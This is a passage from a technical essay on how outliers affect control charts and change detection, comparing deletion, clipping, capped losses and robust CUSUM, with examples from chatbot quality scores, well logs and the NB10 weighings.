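Suppose a baseline consists of 100 values from a standard normal distribution, and a logging fault has added 6 to five of them. The fault raises the mean to 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. It also adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 1.71 to the variance, bringing it to 2.71, so the estimated standard deviation is about 1.65 instead of 1. The table shows the effect on a Shewhart chart with three-sigma limits, along with the effect of cleaning so heavily that the estimate falls to 0.8.

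| Baseline | Control limits | In-control ARL | Delay, upward shift of 1 | Delay, upward shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | −3.0 and 3.0 | 370 | 44 | 2 |
| Five faults left in | −4.6 and 5.2 | about 550,000 | about 89,000 | about 80 |
| Over-cleaned, estimate of 0.8 | −2.4 and 2.4 | 61 | 12 | 1.4 |

For the chatbot's daily score, the equivalent is a fault that lowers it by 12 points on five days in 100. This reduces the chart's lower limit from 74 to 69.5. If the chatbot's average score then fell permanently to 74, the chart would take an average of 80 days to raise an alarm, compared with two days using a baseline without the fault.

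The over-cleaned chart detects shifts quickly, but on a daily score it also raises a false alarm every two months. Repeatedly deleting everything beyond two standard deviations and recalculating is enough to lower the estimated standard deviation to about 0.8. On clean normal data, the estimate falls to 0.88 after the first pass, 0.82 after the second and 0.79 after the third. By then the rule has deleted a tenth of the data, all of it good. A cutoff of three standard deviations does much less harm, since the estimate settles at about 0.98.

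### Screening by quartiles and medians

As with rolling filters, faults inflate the standard deviation that a three-sigma rule uses to find them. In the example above, about one in five of the faulty values would fall inside the inflated limits and remain after the first pass. Quartiles and medians barely change when a few values are extreme, so rules based on them avoid most of this problem.

*Cumulative Sum Chart Modeled under the Presence of Outliers* (2020) tests a rule of this kind, named after the statistician John Tukey. The rule deletes baseline values more than 2.2 interquartile ranges from the median. For normally distributed data, that distance is 2.97 standard deviations, so the rule deletes about 0.3% of good values.

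The simulated baselines contain between 10 and 1,000 samples of five values each, drawn from a standard normal distribution. A small share of the values receive an extra amount, equal to the square of a standard normal variable multiplied by 1, 2 or 3. The additions are always positive and average one, two or three standard deviations, though most are smaller than that and a few much larger. A CUSUM chart of the sample averages then monitors clean data, with a target in-control ARL of 200. For a baseline of 10 samples, 5% contamination and an allowance of 0.25, the results are:

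| Average size of the added outliers | In-control ARL without screening | In-control ARL with screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 302 | 217 |
| 2 standard deviations | 634 | 222 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1,025 | 225 |

Screening worked less well with an allowance of 1. Even the smallest outliers then raised the ARL to 770 without screening and to 280 with it. Larger baselines brought the ARL of screened charts closer to 200, but did not do the same for unscreened charts when contamination was heavy, because more data with the same share of outliers gives the same inflated standard deviation.

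These longer run lengths come with slower detection. The study did not simulate the delay for contaminated baselines, but it can be estimated. With 5% contamination and the largest outliers, the estimated standard deviation in a very large baseline settles at 1.53. Siegmund's approximation, rescaled to allow for this, gives an average delay of about 35 samples for an upward shift of one standard error in the sample averages, compared with about 10 when the estimates are correct.

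Two examples with real data show the delay. In textbook measurements from a manufacturing process, the original chart signalled at the fifteenth sample of the monitoring period. The researchers added random outliers to the baseline, which raised the estimated standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.215 and delayed the signal to the twentieth sample. After Tukey's rule was used to delete six values, the estimate fell to 0.152 and the chart signalled at the sixteenth sample. In the other example, sensors on a person's chest and ankle recorded radio signal strength during cycling and then standing. Planted outliers raised the estimated standard deviation from 3.5 to 7.4 and delayed the alarm, and screening reduced the estimate to about 3.6.

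Zwetsloot and colleagues distrust such demonstrations on existing datasets because an earlier alarm may be false. This is less of a concern here because the uncontaminated baseline provides a reference, but two examples are too few to show how much time screening usually saves.

*Outliers' detection with a sensitive exponentially weighted moving average control chart* (Raji, Riaz and colleagues, 2022) added two screening rules to an EWMA chart, Tukey's and one based on the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from their median). In simulations, both rules made the chart more stable when the baseline contained outliers and reduced the amount of baseline data it needed. *A robust S2 control chart with Tukey's and MAD outlier detectors* (Abbas) applied the same rules to a chart of the variance. Planted outliers again pushed the average in-control ARL above its target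 of 370.

The 2.2 rule is nearly harmless on normally distributed data but does more damage on long-tailed metrics. On an exponential distribution, it deletes 4.5% of good values, all from the upper tail. The estimated standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.73, and the upper three-sigma limit from 4.0 to 3.0. False alarms, already frequent at one in 55 observations, rise to one in 21. A team that screens response lengths this way would be over-cleaning its baseline.

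### Discarding one sample at a time

Analysts usually clean a baseline by calculating trial limits from all the samples, discarding every sample outside them, and repeating both steps with the remaining samples until none falls outside. They should investigate each sample before discarding it, but many practitioners discard it to be safe even when they find no cause.

Shiau and Sun (2009), in *A New Strategy for Phase I Analysis in SPC*, found that this procedure throws away too many good samples. They simulated a million baselines for each setting, with 30 samples of five values and three-sigma limits. Some of the samples came from a process whose mean had shifted. With a shift of four standard deviations, the procedure discarded these numbers on average:

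| Bad samples in the baseline | Good samples discarded | Bad samples discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 0.5 of 27 | 3.0 of 3 |
| 6 of 30 | 2.7 of 24 | 6.0 of 6 |
| 9 of 30 | 7.9 of 21 | 9.0 of 9 |
| 12 of 30 | 12.9 of 18 | 11.9 of 12 |

In the last row, only about five of the 30 samples are left to estimate normal behaviour, because the bad samples move the centre line. When they make up 40% of the baseline, the overall mean is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and the limits for averages of five values are about 0.26 and 2.94. The good samples average zero, which is below the lower limit, so the first pass discards 72% of them and nearly all of the bad ones.

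Shiau and Sun instead propose discarding only the most extreme sample, recalculating the limits, and then checking again. In the same example, the bad samples lie 2.4 from the centre line on average and the good ones 1.6, so the most extreme sample is nearly always bad. Each deletion moves the centre line back towards the good samples, which soon fall within the limits. Across the simulated settings, this procedure discarded almost no good samples and caught about as many bad ones as the usual procedure, or more. On a clean baseline, it discarded 0.0818 samples on average, nearly the same as the usual procedure's 0.0834. Shiau and Sun also suggest investigating all the discarded samples together at the end to avoid repeated interruptions.

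The procedure depends on most of the baseline being good. If 60% of the samples were bad, the centre line would be closer to them, and the good samples would be removed first. Suppose a company collects a 60-day baseline and a worse model version goes live on day 20. One-at-a-time screening would tend to delete the old version's days and treat the worse version as normal. No statistical rule can determine from the scores alone which level was acceptable. The same problem affects tests of AI monitors whose baselines already contain a decline.

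### Isolated faults and lasting shifts in the baseline

The best screening method depends on how the bad values are spread over time. Zwetsloot (2016), in *EWMA control charts in statistical process monitoring*, simulated four patterns of contamination in baselines of 50 samples of five values, with about 10% contamination in each. The simulations compared a Shewhart chart of the sample averages, centred on their median, with an EWMA chart that put a weight of 0.6 on the newest sample. They also included a change-point method, which looked for the single most likely break and, if it found one, deleted the shorter side. The table gives the percentage of bad data that each method found when the bad values had shifted by one standard deviation.

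| Pattern of contamination | Shewhart | EWMA, λ = 0.6 | Change-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole samples, scattered | 29.8 | 26.2 | 4.1 |
| One lasting shift in the last five samples | 30.7 | 55.6 | 90.7 |
| Several shifts of five samples each | 26.1 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Single values, scattered across samples | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Since the pattern is usually unknown, Zwetsloot recommends the EWMA chart or a similar method. For each pattern and shift size, the mean squared error of the EWMA chart's estimate of the mean was at most 36% higher than that of the best method.

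All the methods failed when the bad values were scattered one by one. Even when those values were shifted by two standard deviations, the best method found only 3.4% of them, because one moderately wrong value has little effect on an average of five. Daily chatbot scores average far more conversations, so finding scattered grading faults requires checking individual conversations.

In the second row of the table, a lasting shift counts as contamination, so deleting it counts as a success. Deleting such a shift does less damage in the baseline than in a live stream. If the last five samples come from a worse model version and the analyst removes them, the limits still describe the old version, and the chart can raise an alarm when monitoring starts. But the company loses time if nobody asks why those five samples were different.

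### Sound limits without deletion

In *Robust control charts for time series data*, Croux, Gelper and Mahieu limit the influence of extreme values on the baseline estimates rather than deleting those values. Their chart is designed for metrics that have trends and whose values depend on earlier ones. It uses Holt-Winters forecasting, which keeps a running estimate of a series' level and trend and adds them to predict the next value. The chart plots the forecast error, the difference between the actual value $y_t$ and the forecast $\hat y_t$.

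In the ordinary version, an outlier distorts the level and trend and so spoils the next forecasts. The robust version updates them with a clipped value,

$$y_t^* = \hat y_t + \hat\sigma_t \max\left[-2,\; \min\left(2,\; \frac{y_t - \hat y_t}{\hat\sigma_t}\right)\right],$$

where $\hat\sigma_t$ is a running estimate of the typical forecast error. A value can therefore pull the forecast by no more than two typical errors. The control limits also come from an estimate of spread that caps each baseline error. But the chart plots the raw error, so an outlier in the live stream can still raise an alarm at its full size.

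Croux and colleagues simulated series with a slowly changing trend, using 1,000 runs per setting and limits meant to give false alarms on 5% of observations. They raised 10% of the live values by five standard deviations. With 100 clean baseline values, the ordinary and robust charts each detected 90% of these outliers. When 5% of the baseline values were outliers of the same size, the ordinary chart detected 76% and the robust chart 85%. The false-alarm rate when the live data had no outliers fell to 0.9% for the ordinary chart and 3.7% for the robust one, so the robust limits were still somewhat too wide.

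The robust chart also had fewer false alarms after a real outlier. With live outliers of 20 standard deviations, the ordinary chart flagged 23% of the normal observations, mostly because its forecasts were wrong after each outlier, while the robust chart flagged 8%. Both charts gave more false alarms than intended even in clean data. With a baseline of 50 values, the rates were 7.3% for the ordinary chart and 8.6% for the robust one. Both charts choose their forecasting weights and set their limits on the same data, which tends to make the errors look too small. For charts that monitor forecast errors, Zwetsloot and colleagues advise fitting the model on the first part of the baseline and calculating the limits from its errors on the second.

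Monthly figures for housing starts from 1968 to 1996 gave a similar result. The baseline contained two large outliers, near 1971 and 1977. They widened the ordinary chart's limits so much that it never signalled in the 192 months after the baseline, while the robust chart signalled in January 1984.

A lasting shift eventually disappears from any chart of forecast errors because the forecasts catch up with it, but clipping slows this down. Suppose the level jumps by five times the typical forecast error, the forecast gives the newest value a weight of 0.4, and we ignore trend, noise and changes in $\hat\sigma_t$. The ordinary chart's errors are then 5, 3 and 1.8, so only two exceed a limit of 1.96. The robust chart's errors are 5, 4.2, 3.4, 2.6 and 1.8, which gives four alarms. Croux and colleagues say the chart needs new limits after such a break, but they leave the method for setting them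 to future research.

### Which baseline values to exclude

The outliers in these simulations were added deliberately, so removing them was always correct. In the CUSUM study, they appeared only in the baseline, not in the monitoring data. In real data, an extreme value may be part of the metric's normal behaviour, and if so, similar values will keep appearing.

Suppose the five values near +6 in the first example were real, perhaps because one day in 20 brings an unusual kind of request. If the analyst deletes them and sets the limits at ±3, the chart will alarm about once every 19 observations although nothing has changed. If the analyst keeps them, it will still alarm about once every 26 observations, because three-sigma limits do not suit data with two separate clusters. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend setting limits at percentiles of the actual distribution when it is far from normal.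 Charting the unusual requests separately would also work, if the operator can identify them.

Zwetsloot and colleagues allow a value to be removed only when its cause has been identified. Analysts can therefore use a screening rule to choose which values to investigate, but should not delete a value just because the rule flags it. They describe a cycle of checking stability, fitting a model and removing values with known causes, and advise against choosing a distribution until the process is stable. The statistician Donald Wheeler goes further and argues against cleaning the data at all.

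Zwetsloot's thesis gives an example in which the causes of unusual counts were clear. An educational institute tracked weekly brochure requests through its website. In the 2014 baseline, the counts for weeks 25 and 44 included test requests from the webmaster, and in weeks 32 and 33 a server problem had disabled the form. These four counts did not reflect how many people wanted a brochure, so they did not belong in the baseline. In the 2015 data, an EWMA chart signalled in week 17 that requests had fallen. The institute had changed its website's headings in week 15, which lowered its rank in search engines, and it reversed the change in week 19.

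## Detectors that limit an outlier's weight instead of deleting it

Deleting outliers from a live stream hides large shifts, but keeping every value at full size can cause false alarms. On a CUSUM chart with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, one faulty value ten standard deviations above the mean adds 9.5 to the upper sum and sets off an alarm by itself. If a logging script produces one such value a month, the operator gets a false alarm every month, whatever the chart's average run length on clean data. Robust detectors keep the suspect value but limit its influence, which usually prevents a single fault from raising an alarm while still allowing a lasting shift to raise one.

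### Clipping the values

Douglas Hawkins proposed clipping for CUSUM charts in 1993. With a cap at three standard deviations, the faulty value of 10 counts as 3 and adds only 2.5 to the sum. It then takes about two such values in a row to reach the threshold, which a real shift of that size produces immediately.

The delay formula from the deletion calculations also works here. After a shift of $d$ standard deviations, the average clipped value is

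$$m_c = d - \big[\varphi(3-d) - (3-d)\,\Phi(d-3)\big],$$

where the bracket is the average amount that the cap cuts off (the lower cap hardly matters for an upward shift). The approximate delay is then $5/(m_c - 0.5)$.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Approximate delay, unclipped | Approximate delay, clipped at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
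| 5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

For a shift of five, the formula gives a detection delay of 2.0 observations with clipping and about 100 with deletion. On clean data, clipping lengthens the delay for a shift of one by 2%. As with deletion, the formula slightly underestimates the delay for the largest shifts, because two steps of 2.5 do not pass the threshold and a chart starting at zero needs a third. With a cap of 3.1, two steps would be enough to raise an alarm, whether they came from a shift or from faults.

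Even with clipping, about one isolated fault in ten still leads to a false alarm, by a rough calculation. One clipped fault raises an upper sum of zero to 2.5, the same value as the head start described earlier, and the sum usually falls back from there. An alarm is more likely if the sum is already above zero when the fault arrives.

Outliers distort charts of spread more than charts of the mean, since a value ten standard deviations out has a squared deviation of 100 times the variance. *Robust CUSUM charts for monitoring the process mean and variance* calls this the most critical problem with charts that assume a normal distribution, and investigates clipping observations as one remedy. Clipping also preserves more of a real change in spread than deletion does. If a metric's standard deviation doubles, its variance rises fourfold, but the measured rise is about 3.1-fold after clipping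 and 2.3-fold after deletion.

### Waiting for a second outlier

In 1982, Lucas and Crosier compared a standard CUSUM scheme with four modified ones on a contaminated normal distribution, which has longer tails than the normal. A modified scheme that ignored the first suspected outlier but raised an alarm after two in a row performed well.

Like the alarm on two successive deletions, this rule depends on faults being independent and so rarely occurring twice in a row. If one value in 100 is faulty, two neighbouring values are both faulty about once in 10,000 pairs. With a cutoff at three standard deviations, the CUSUM chart with this rule takes about 3.8 observations to detect a shift of three standard deviations, 2.6 for a shift of four and 2.1 for a shift of five. Small shifts produce few outliers, so the chart detects them almost as quickly as usual.

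Clipping detects a shift of three faster because it uses every extreme value, including isolated ones. The two-in-a-row rule is better at ignoring isolated faults, which leave its sum unchanged. Neither method handles bursts of faults well. For example, if the grading model is down for an hour and the script records every missing grade as zero, a chart of single conversations receives hundreds of extreme values in a row.

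### Capping the squared error

Fearnhead and Rigaill, in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, divide a stream into segments, each with its own level, instead of keeping a running sum. The best division has the lowest total cost, which consists of the misfit of every value to its segment's level plus a fixed penalty $\beta$ for each changepoint. Ordinary methods measure misfit by the squared error. Here the squared error has a cap, which Fearnhead, in *Changepoints and Outliers*, a set of lecture slides, writes as

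$$\ell(z) = \min\{K, z^2\},$$

where $z$ is the distance of a value from the level of its segment.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the cap is $K = 9$ and the penalty per changepoint is 13.8, a standard choice for 1,000 values. An outlier left in the current segment adds at most 9 to the total being minimised, whether it lies 4 or 4,000 standard deviations away. Giving it its own segment requires a changepoint on each side, which adds 27.6. Even if the outlier is the newest value and needs only one changepoint, the penalty of 13.8 is more than 9, so a single outlier can never create a segment.

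Four shifted values in a row can justify a separate segment if they lie far from the old level and close to each other. Leaving them in the old segment adds 36 to the total the method minimises, while a separate segment adds 27.6 for its two changepoints and about 3 for the values' scatter around the new level. The method therefore recognises the episode even if the stream later returns to normal. While the shift is still in progress, a new segment needs only one changepoint. Two values are then usually enough, because they add 18 in the old segment and about 14.8 in a new one.

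This argument depends on the cap. The Huber loss, a common alternative, follows the squared error up to a limit and then grows linearly. With the limit at three standard deviations, a value 6.1 standard deviations away adds 27.6 to the loss, and the detector gives anything further out its own segment. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that the same happens with any loss that increases without bound, provided the outlier is extreme enough.

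They also show that using the Huber loss in a CUSUM-type test amounts to clipping the data. That test tolerates extreme outliers, but it does not check whether the suspect values are close to each other. If the three newest values are 5, 12 and 30, the clipped CUSUM counts each as 3 and raises an alarm. With the capped squared error, a new level can fit only one of the three. Starting a new segment therefore costs 31.8 (13.8 for the change plus 18 for the two values that don't fit), while treating all three as outliers costs 27, so the method reports no change. The capped error helps with erratic faults, but not with a script that records a run of zeros, because a new level fits identical values exactly.

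The calculation can run live. For every possible current level $\theta$, the algorithm stores the lowest total cost so far, $Q_t(\theta)$, and updates it with each new value $y_t$:

$$Q_t(\theta) = \min\{Q_{t-1}(\theta),\; Q_{t-1} + \beta\} + \ell(y_t - \theta).$$

Here $Q_{t-1}$ is the smallest stored cost over all levels. The first option inside the brackets continues the current segment, and the second starts a new one and adds the penalty. A laptop processed a million simulated values that contained no changes in about four seconds. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) adds the same kind of cap to another online detector.

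#### The well-log data

Fearnhead and Rigaill tested the method on measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole. Real changes occur where the probe passes from one type of rock to another, but the probe also malfunctions for short periods and records very low values. Most earlier analyses used the data with those outliers already removed, which is little help to a drilling crew that needs to detect rock changes as they happen. On the raw data, segmentation by ordinary squared error could not distinguish the malfunctions from the rock changes.

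With a cap at two standard deviations and a penalty of 70 times the noise variance, the new method found all the obvious changes and did not mistake any cluster of outliers for a change. The penalty was set high to allow for correlation between neighbouring values. The method took 21 to 27 observations to detect each change except the last, which was less pronounced and took 40.

These delays follow from the settings. A far value adds 4 to the loss if it is placed in the old segment and about 0.9 on average if it is placed in a new one. Each such value therefore favours a changepoint by 3.1, and about 23 are needed to exceed the penalty of 70. For a chatbot's daily score, that would take more than three weeks. Raising the cap shortens the delay but gives outliers more weight. The data also have no independent record of the rock layers, so "all the obvious changes" is a judgement by eye.

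#### Simulated and resampled data

Fearnhead and Rigaill tested the capped loss on simulated data, where the true signal is known. They added noise from Student's t-distribution to six test signals, varying the tails from very long to nearly normal. When the tails were long, the capped loss gave the most accurate estimate of the signal in almost every scenario. When the noise was close to normal, it usually lost little accuracy.

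The method did badly in one scenario with nearly normal noise, where the signal alternated between levels and the segments were only slightly longer than the shortest it could recognise. It could then treat every second segment as a group of outliers and report no changes at all. The capped loss was clearly the best at placing changepoints in two scenarios but poor in another, and the Huber loss placed them best overall.

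Researchers also use change detection to find where tumour cells have gained or lost copies of stretches of DNA. A standard software package shrinks outliers before this search. Fearnhead and Rigaill report that their capping method outperformed approaches with such a cleaning step on realistic profiles, made by resampling real data with known changes. This result supports handling outliers inside the detector, where a suspect value can still count as evidence for a new level.

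### Small shifts among large outliers

*Robust Change Detection for Large-Scale Data Streams* (Zhang, Mei and Shi, 2019) addresses a harder case, in which a few of many streams undergo small, lasting changes amid large, temporary outliers. For a chatbot, the streams might be quality scores for 100 separate topics.

Each stream has its own CUSUM. An ordinary CUSUM adds the logarithm of the ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the heights of the probability curve at the new value $x$ before and after the expected shift. For a normal metric and an expected shift of one standard deviation, this equals $x - 0.5$, the familiar step with its allowance. The robust version adds

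$$\frac{f_1(x)^\alpha - f_0(x)^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

instead. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary step. With $\alpha = 0.51$, the steps are very different for extreme values:

| New value | Ordinary CUSUM | Clipped at 3 | Robust version, α = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 0.00 |

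The robust version uses a lower threshold, so its steps are smaller throughout. They also shrink as the value becomes more extreme, because both curves are almost flat at zero far from the centre. A value of 10 adds almost nothing to the sum. To combine the streams, the scheme subtracts a fixed amount from each stream's sum, leaves out any negative results and raises an alarm when the total of the others is large enough.

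#### The false-alarm breakdown point

The false-alarm breakdown point is the smallest share of outliers that can make a chart's designed average run length unreliable. It assumes the worst possible outliers.

For the robust version, the average step in normal operation is −0.155, which keeps the sum near zero. The largest step that any value can produce is 0.51. If a share $\varepsilon$ of values are outliers of the most damaging size, the sum starts to climb when

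$$0.51\,\varepsilon > 0.155\,(1-\varepsilon),$$

which happens at 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.51$ because it maximises this percentage for an expected shift of one. An ordinary CUSUM for a normal metric has a breakdown point of zero, because its steps have no upper limit and even a tiny share of outliers can drive the sum up if they are large enough.

The same reasoning applies to clipping. With a cap at $c$ and an allowance of 0.5, the breakdown point is $0.5/c$:

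| Cap | Breakdown point | Capped values needed for an alarm, starting from zero | Approximate delay for a shift of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 3 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 2 | 10.0 |
| None | 0% | 1, if above 5.5 | 10 |

A lower cap makes the detector tolerate more outliers but slows detection. It also lengthens the time between false alarms, so the alarm threshold can be lowered to remove part of the added delay.

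The breakdown point measures only false alarms, so a chart that never signals would have a perfect one. Outliers can still cause more false alarms before they reach that limit. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, false alarms became more frequent as outliers increased, even below 23.3%, though much more slowly than for the ordinary charts.

A metric with long tails, such as response length, may need no separate rule for outliers if the chart models its distribution realistically. Zhang and colleagues found that the ordinary CUSUM has the highest breakdown point for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal. With an expected shift of one, its log-likelihood ratio always lies between −1 and 1, so a single extreme value can move the chart by at most one.

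#### The cost on clean data

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 streams and set each scheme to give one false alarm in about 5,000 time steps on clean data. They then kept those thresholds but drew 10% of values from a normal distribution with three times the usual standard deviation. For the contaminated data, they report an efficiency score, which is the logarithm of the in-control run length divided by the detection delay. Higher scores are better.

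| Streams that shifted, out of 100 | Clean-data delay, ordinary | Clean-data delay, robust | Score with outliers, ordinary | Score with outliers, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 15.2 | 18.6 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.80 | 1.66 |

With ten affected streams, the robust scheme has a 23% longer delay than the ordinary scheme on clean data, but its score on contaminated data is more than 50% higher. With one affected stream, the robust scheme scores worse. The score is a poor guide there because it can reward constant alarms. A chart that signalled every eight steps regardless of the data would score 0.26, almost the same as the ordinary scheme's 0.27.

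The simulations cover only shifts of the expected size, and the method is slow to detect much larger ones. The chart's average step is 0.155 after a shift of one and 0.34 after a shift of two, but only 0.05 after a shift of five and 0.01 after a shift of six. The chart would take about three times as long to detect a shift of five as a shift of one, and about twelve times as long to detect a shift of six. The method gives extreme values almost no weight, which brings back the main fault of deletion. Clipping avoids this problem because the weight of an extreme value stops growing but never falls.

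### How well any robust detector can do

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, prove limits that apply to every detector. In their model, each value has a probability of up to $\varepsilon$ of coming from an arbitrary distribution, which may differ from one moment to the next. The detector must keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level. As the shift grows, the best possible delay goes through four stages:

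| Size of the shift | Best possible delay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | No guarantee of detection | Outliers can hide the shift, or the baseline is too short |
| Moderate | Falls with the square of the shift | Ordinary noise |
| Large | Falls more slowly | Long tails |
| Very large | Stops falling | The share of outliers |

Outliers can hide a shift completely. If the normal values rise while the outliers switch from high to low, the overall distribution may stay the same, and no calculation on it can reveal the change. If 10% of values may be outliers and the operator knows only that the variance of the normal values is at most 1, a lasting shift of up to 0.22 standard deviations can stay hidden indefinitely. *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) points out that an attacker could deliberately hide a shift this way or create a false changepoint, and that detection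 may be impossible once half the values are contaminated.

The last stage occurs because a run of values at the new level might consist entirely of outliers. With 10% contamination, a given run of three values is all outliers once in 1,000 cases. A detector with a false-alarm risk of about 1 in 1,000 must therefore wait for about three values, however large the shift. The two-in-a-row rule of 1982 applies the same idea to rarer faults.

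Tang and colleagues also built a detector that comes close to these limits. At each moment, it compares the start of the stream with the most recent stretches of many different lengths. It uses medians for short stretches and a robust mean estimate for longer ones, and raises an alarm if any two estimates it compares differ by more than a threshold. In simulations, they drew 10% of values from a wide normal distribution and shifted the rest after value 600 of 2,400. They ran 2,000 simulations for each size of shift and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

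All four stages appeared. Shifts of up to 0.03 standard deviations with Laplace noise, or 0.01 with a very long-tailed t-distribution, produced no more alarms than no shift. For larger shifts, the delay fell and then stayed level, even for shifts of 100,000 standard deviations. A robust detector therefore does not have to become slower as shifts grow, unlike deletion or the method of Zhang and colleagues. The single-stream simulations did not include an ordinary CUSUM for comparison, so they do not show how much worse the robust detector performs on clean data. The operator also has to supply the share of outliers and a description of the tails, which a team monitoring a new AI system may not know.

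The robust mean inside this detector itself trims some values. It uses half the values to find the shortest interval that holds most of them, and estimates the mean from the other half. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (2022) warns that this step might hide or remove true changepoints. The risk is greatest when a stretch of data straddles the change, because the trimming can discard values at the newer level when they are in the minority. Tang and colleagues reduce this risk by trying many stretches, some of which begin after the change and contain mostly shifted values.

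In their tests on several metrics at once, a filter reduces the weight of suspicious observations before the test for a shift in the mean. In some of the simulations, the strictest setting removed nearly all the weight from the data, so the test gave practically no false alarms but also detected practically no real shifts. A slightly looser setting worked only when the expected shift was close to the true one, and with further loosening the filter became effectively inactive. An operator who tuned such a filter only on its false-alarm rate would choose the setting that misses nearly all real shifts.

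### Brief events and rare extremes

Most of these methods distinguish outliers from shifts by how long they last. In one experiment that Fearnhead and Rigaill analysed, researchers tampered with a wireless device at known times, while people moving nearby briefly disturbed its signal. The capped loss reliably distinguished the tampering from these disturbances. The brief disturbances were unimportant there, but a chatbot that gives dangerous answers for one afternoon has failed even if it recovers by evening.

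With the cap of 9 and penalty of 13.8, a three-day episode of very low scores adds 27 to the objective if the scores are treated as outliers and at least 27.6 if they are treated as a segment, so the final analysis will show no change. A live version would usually report a change on the second day and withdraw it two days after the scores recover. The operator learns of the episode only if the first report triggers an alert. With the well-log settings, an episode would have to last about 23 observations before a provisional report appeared.

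A lasting rise in rare extremes is even harder to detect. In the earlier example, one conversation in 100 begins to score ten standard deviations below the mean. Such failures may persist for months, but they seldom occur next to each other. The capped squared error gives each one a penalty of 9 at any level near normal, so no new level improves the fit and the method never reports a change. The robust CUSUM of Zhang and colleagues gives these failures almost no weight.

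On a stream of 10,000 conversations a day, the CUSUM chart above gives about 21 false alarms daily. After clipping, the 100 failures would add roughly ten more, which is hard to notice on any one day. Without clipping, nearly every failure would raise an alarm. As with deletion, a daily count of the values beyond the cap recovers the lost evidence.

Another solution is to require agreement between measurements instead of waiting. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, describes sensor networks in which an attacker controls one sensor. The network raises an alarm only after the CUSUM charts of two sensors have crossed their thresholds, so the compromised sensor cannot trigger one alone. Similarly, two unrelated grading models could score the same conversations. A fault in one grader would not raise an alarm, but an afternoon of bad answers would affect both sets of scores.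 This method requires grading every conversation twice and fails if both graders share a weakness.

Suspect values need to remain visible whichever detector an operator chooses. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) criticises robust trackers that silently reduce the weight of outliers. Its method keeps the outlier check separate and records each rejected value as an event whose cause should be found. It also uses a physical limit on how fast the measured quantity can change to tell the causes apart. A chatbot's quality score has no such limit, since a new model version can change it overnight.

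## Historical records from a weight standard and the Antarctic ozone hole

The researchers in the simulations knew what caused the extreme values. Two well-known records show what people did with extreme values when they did not know the cause. One is a series of weighings of a small steel weight, and the other is NASA's satellite data on ozone over Antarctica.

### One hundred weighings of NB10

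NB10 is a chrome steel weight that the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) acquired around 1940. Its nominal weight is 10 grams, but it is slightly lighter. In 1963 and 1964, one of two operators weighed it each week on the same instrument and recorded the result to the nearest microgram, a millionth of a gram. Every value starts with 9.999, so analysts usually give only the last three digits, writing 9.999591 grams as 591.

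A laboratory re-weighs its own standard because the standard's mass should stay the same. The National Bureau of Standards' *Realistic Uncertainties and The Mass Measurement Process* (1967) recommends including a standard in routine calibrations as an extra "unknown", to check accuracy and build a record of precision. Li's remedy for a drifting grading model, re-scoring a fixed set of examples, works the same way. The reasoning for charting such results comes from Eisenhart's *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems* (1963), which treats measurement as a production process whose products are numbers, so that quality control methods apply to it.

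Wheeler (2014), in *Don’t We Need to Remove the Outliers?*, uses the NB10 data to argue against deletion. The 100 values have a mean of 595.4 and a standard deviation of 6.47 micrograms. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation fits them badly because it is too low in the middle and too high on either side. Seven values look like outliers, four below 586 and three above 606. Without them, the mean is 595.6, the standard deviation is 3.74, and a normal curve fits the other 93 values much better.

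However, that curve is a poor guide to the next weighing. It predicts a value as extreme as the deleted ones about once in 190 weighings, but the Bureau had recorded seven in 100.

Wheeler explains that estimating a parameter and characterising a process are different tasks. When estimating a parameter, an analyst assumes that all the values come from one distribution, and outliers interfere with finding its mean and spread. An analyst characterising a process first asks whether a single distribution produced the values. Wheeler asks where the outliers came from if it did.

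Deleting the outliers changes the estimated weight of NB10 by only 0.2 micrograms, but it makes a single weighing look 1.7 times as precise as it was. The Bureau's customers relied on that precision, and the Bureau opposed deleting outliers when estimating it. *Chapter 6 Measurement Error*, a set of notes on a statistics textbook, quotes the Bureau's policy of accepting "all data that cannot be rejected for cause". Pontius, in *Measurement Philosophy of the Pilot Program for Mass Calibration*, a Bureau report of 1966, likewise wanted stated uncertainties to reflect all the data that the process had produced. Similarly, a chatbot's average score without outliers may describe a typical conversation well, but users also have the conversations that the filter deleted.

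### Setting limits without deletion

Wheeler plotted all 100 values on an XmR chart, a Shewhart chart of single values. Its limits come from the moving ranges, which are the absolute differences between consecutive values. An isolated outlier affects only two of the 99 moving ranges, and a lasting shift affects only one.

The median moving range in the NB10 data is 4.0 micrograms. For independent, normally distributed values, it equals 0.954 standard deviations, so the estimated standard deviation is 4.0/0.954 = 4.19 micrograms. The three-sigma limits are then 582.8 and 608.0. The table compares them with the limits from other estimates.

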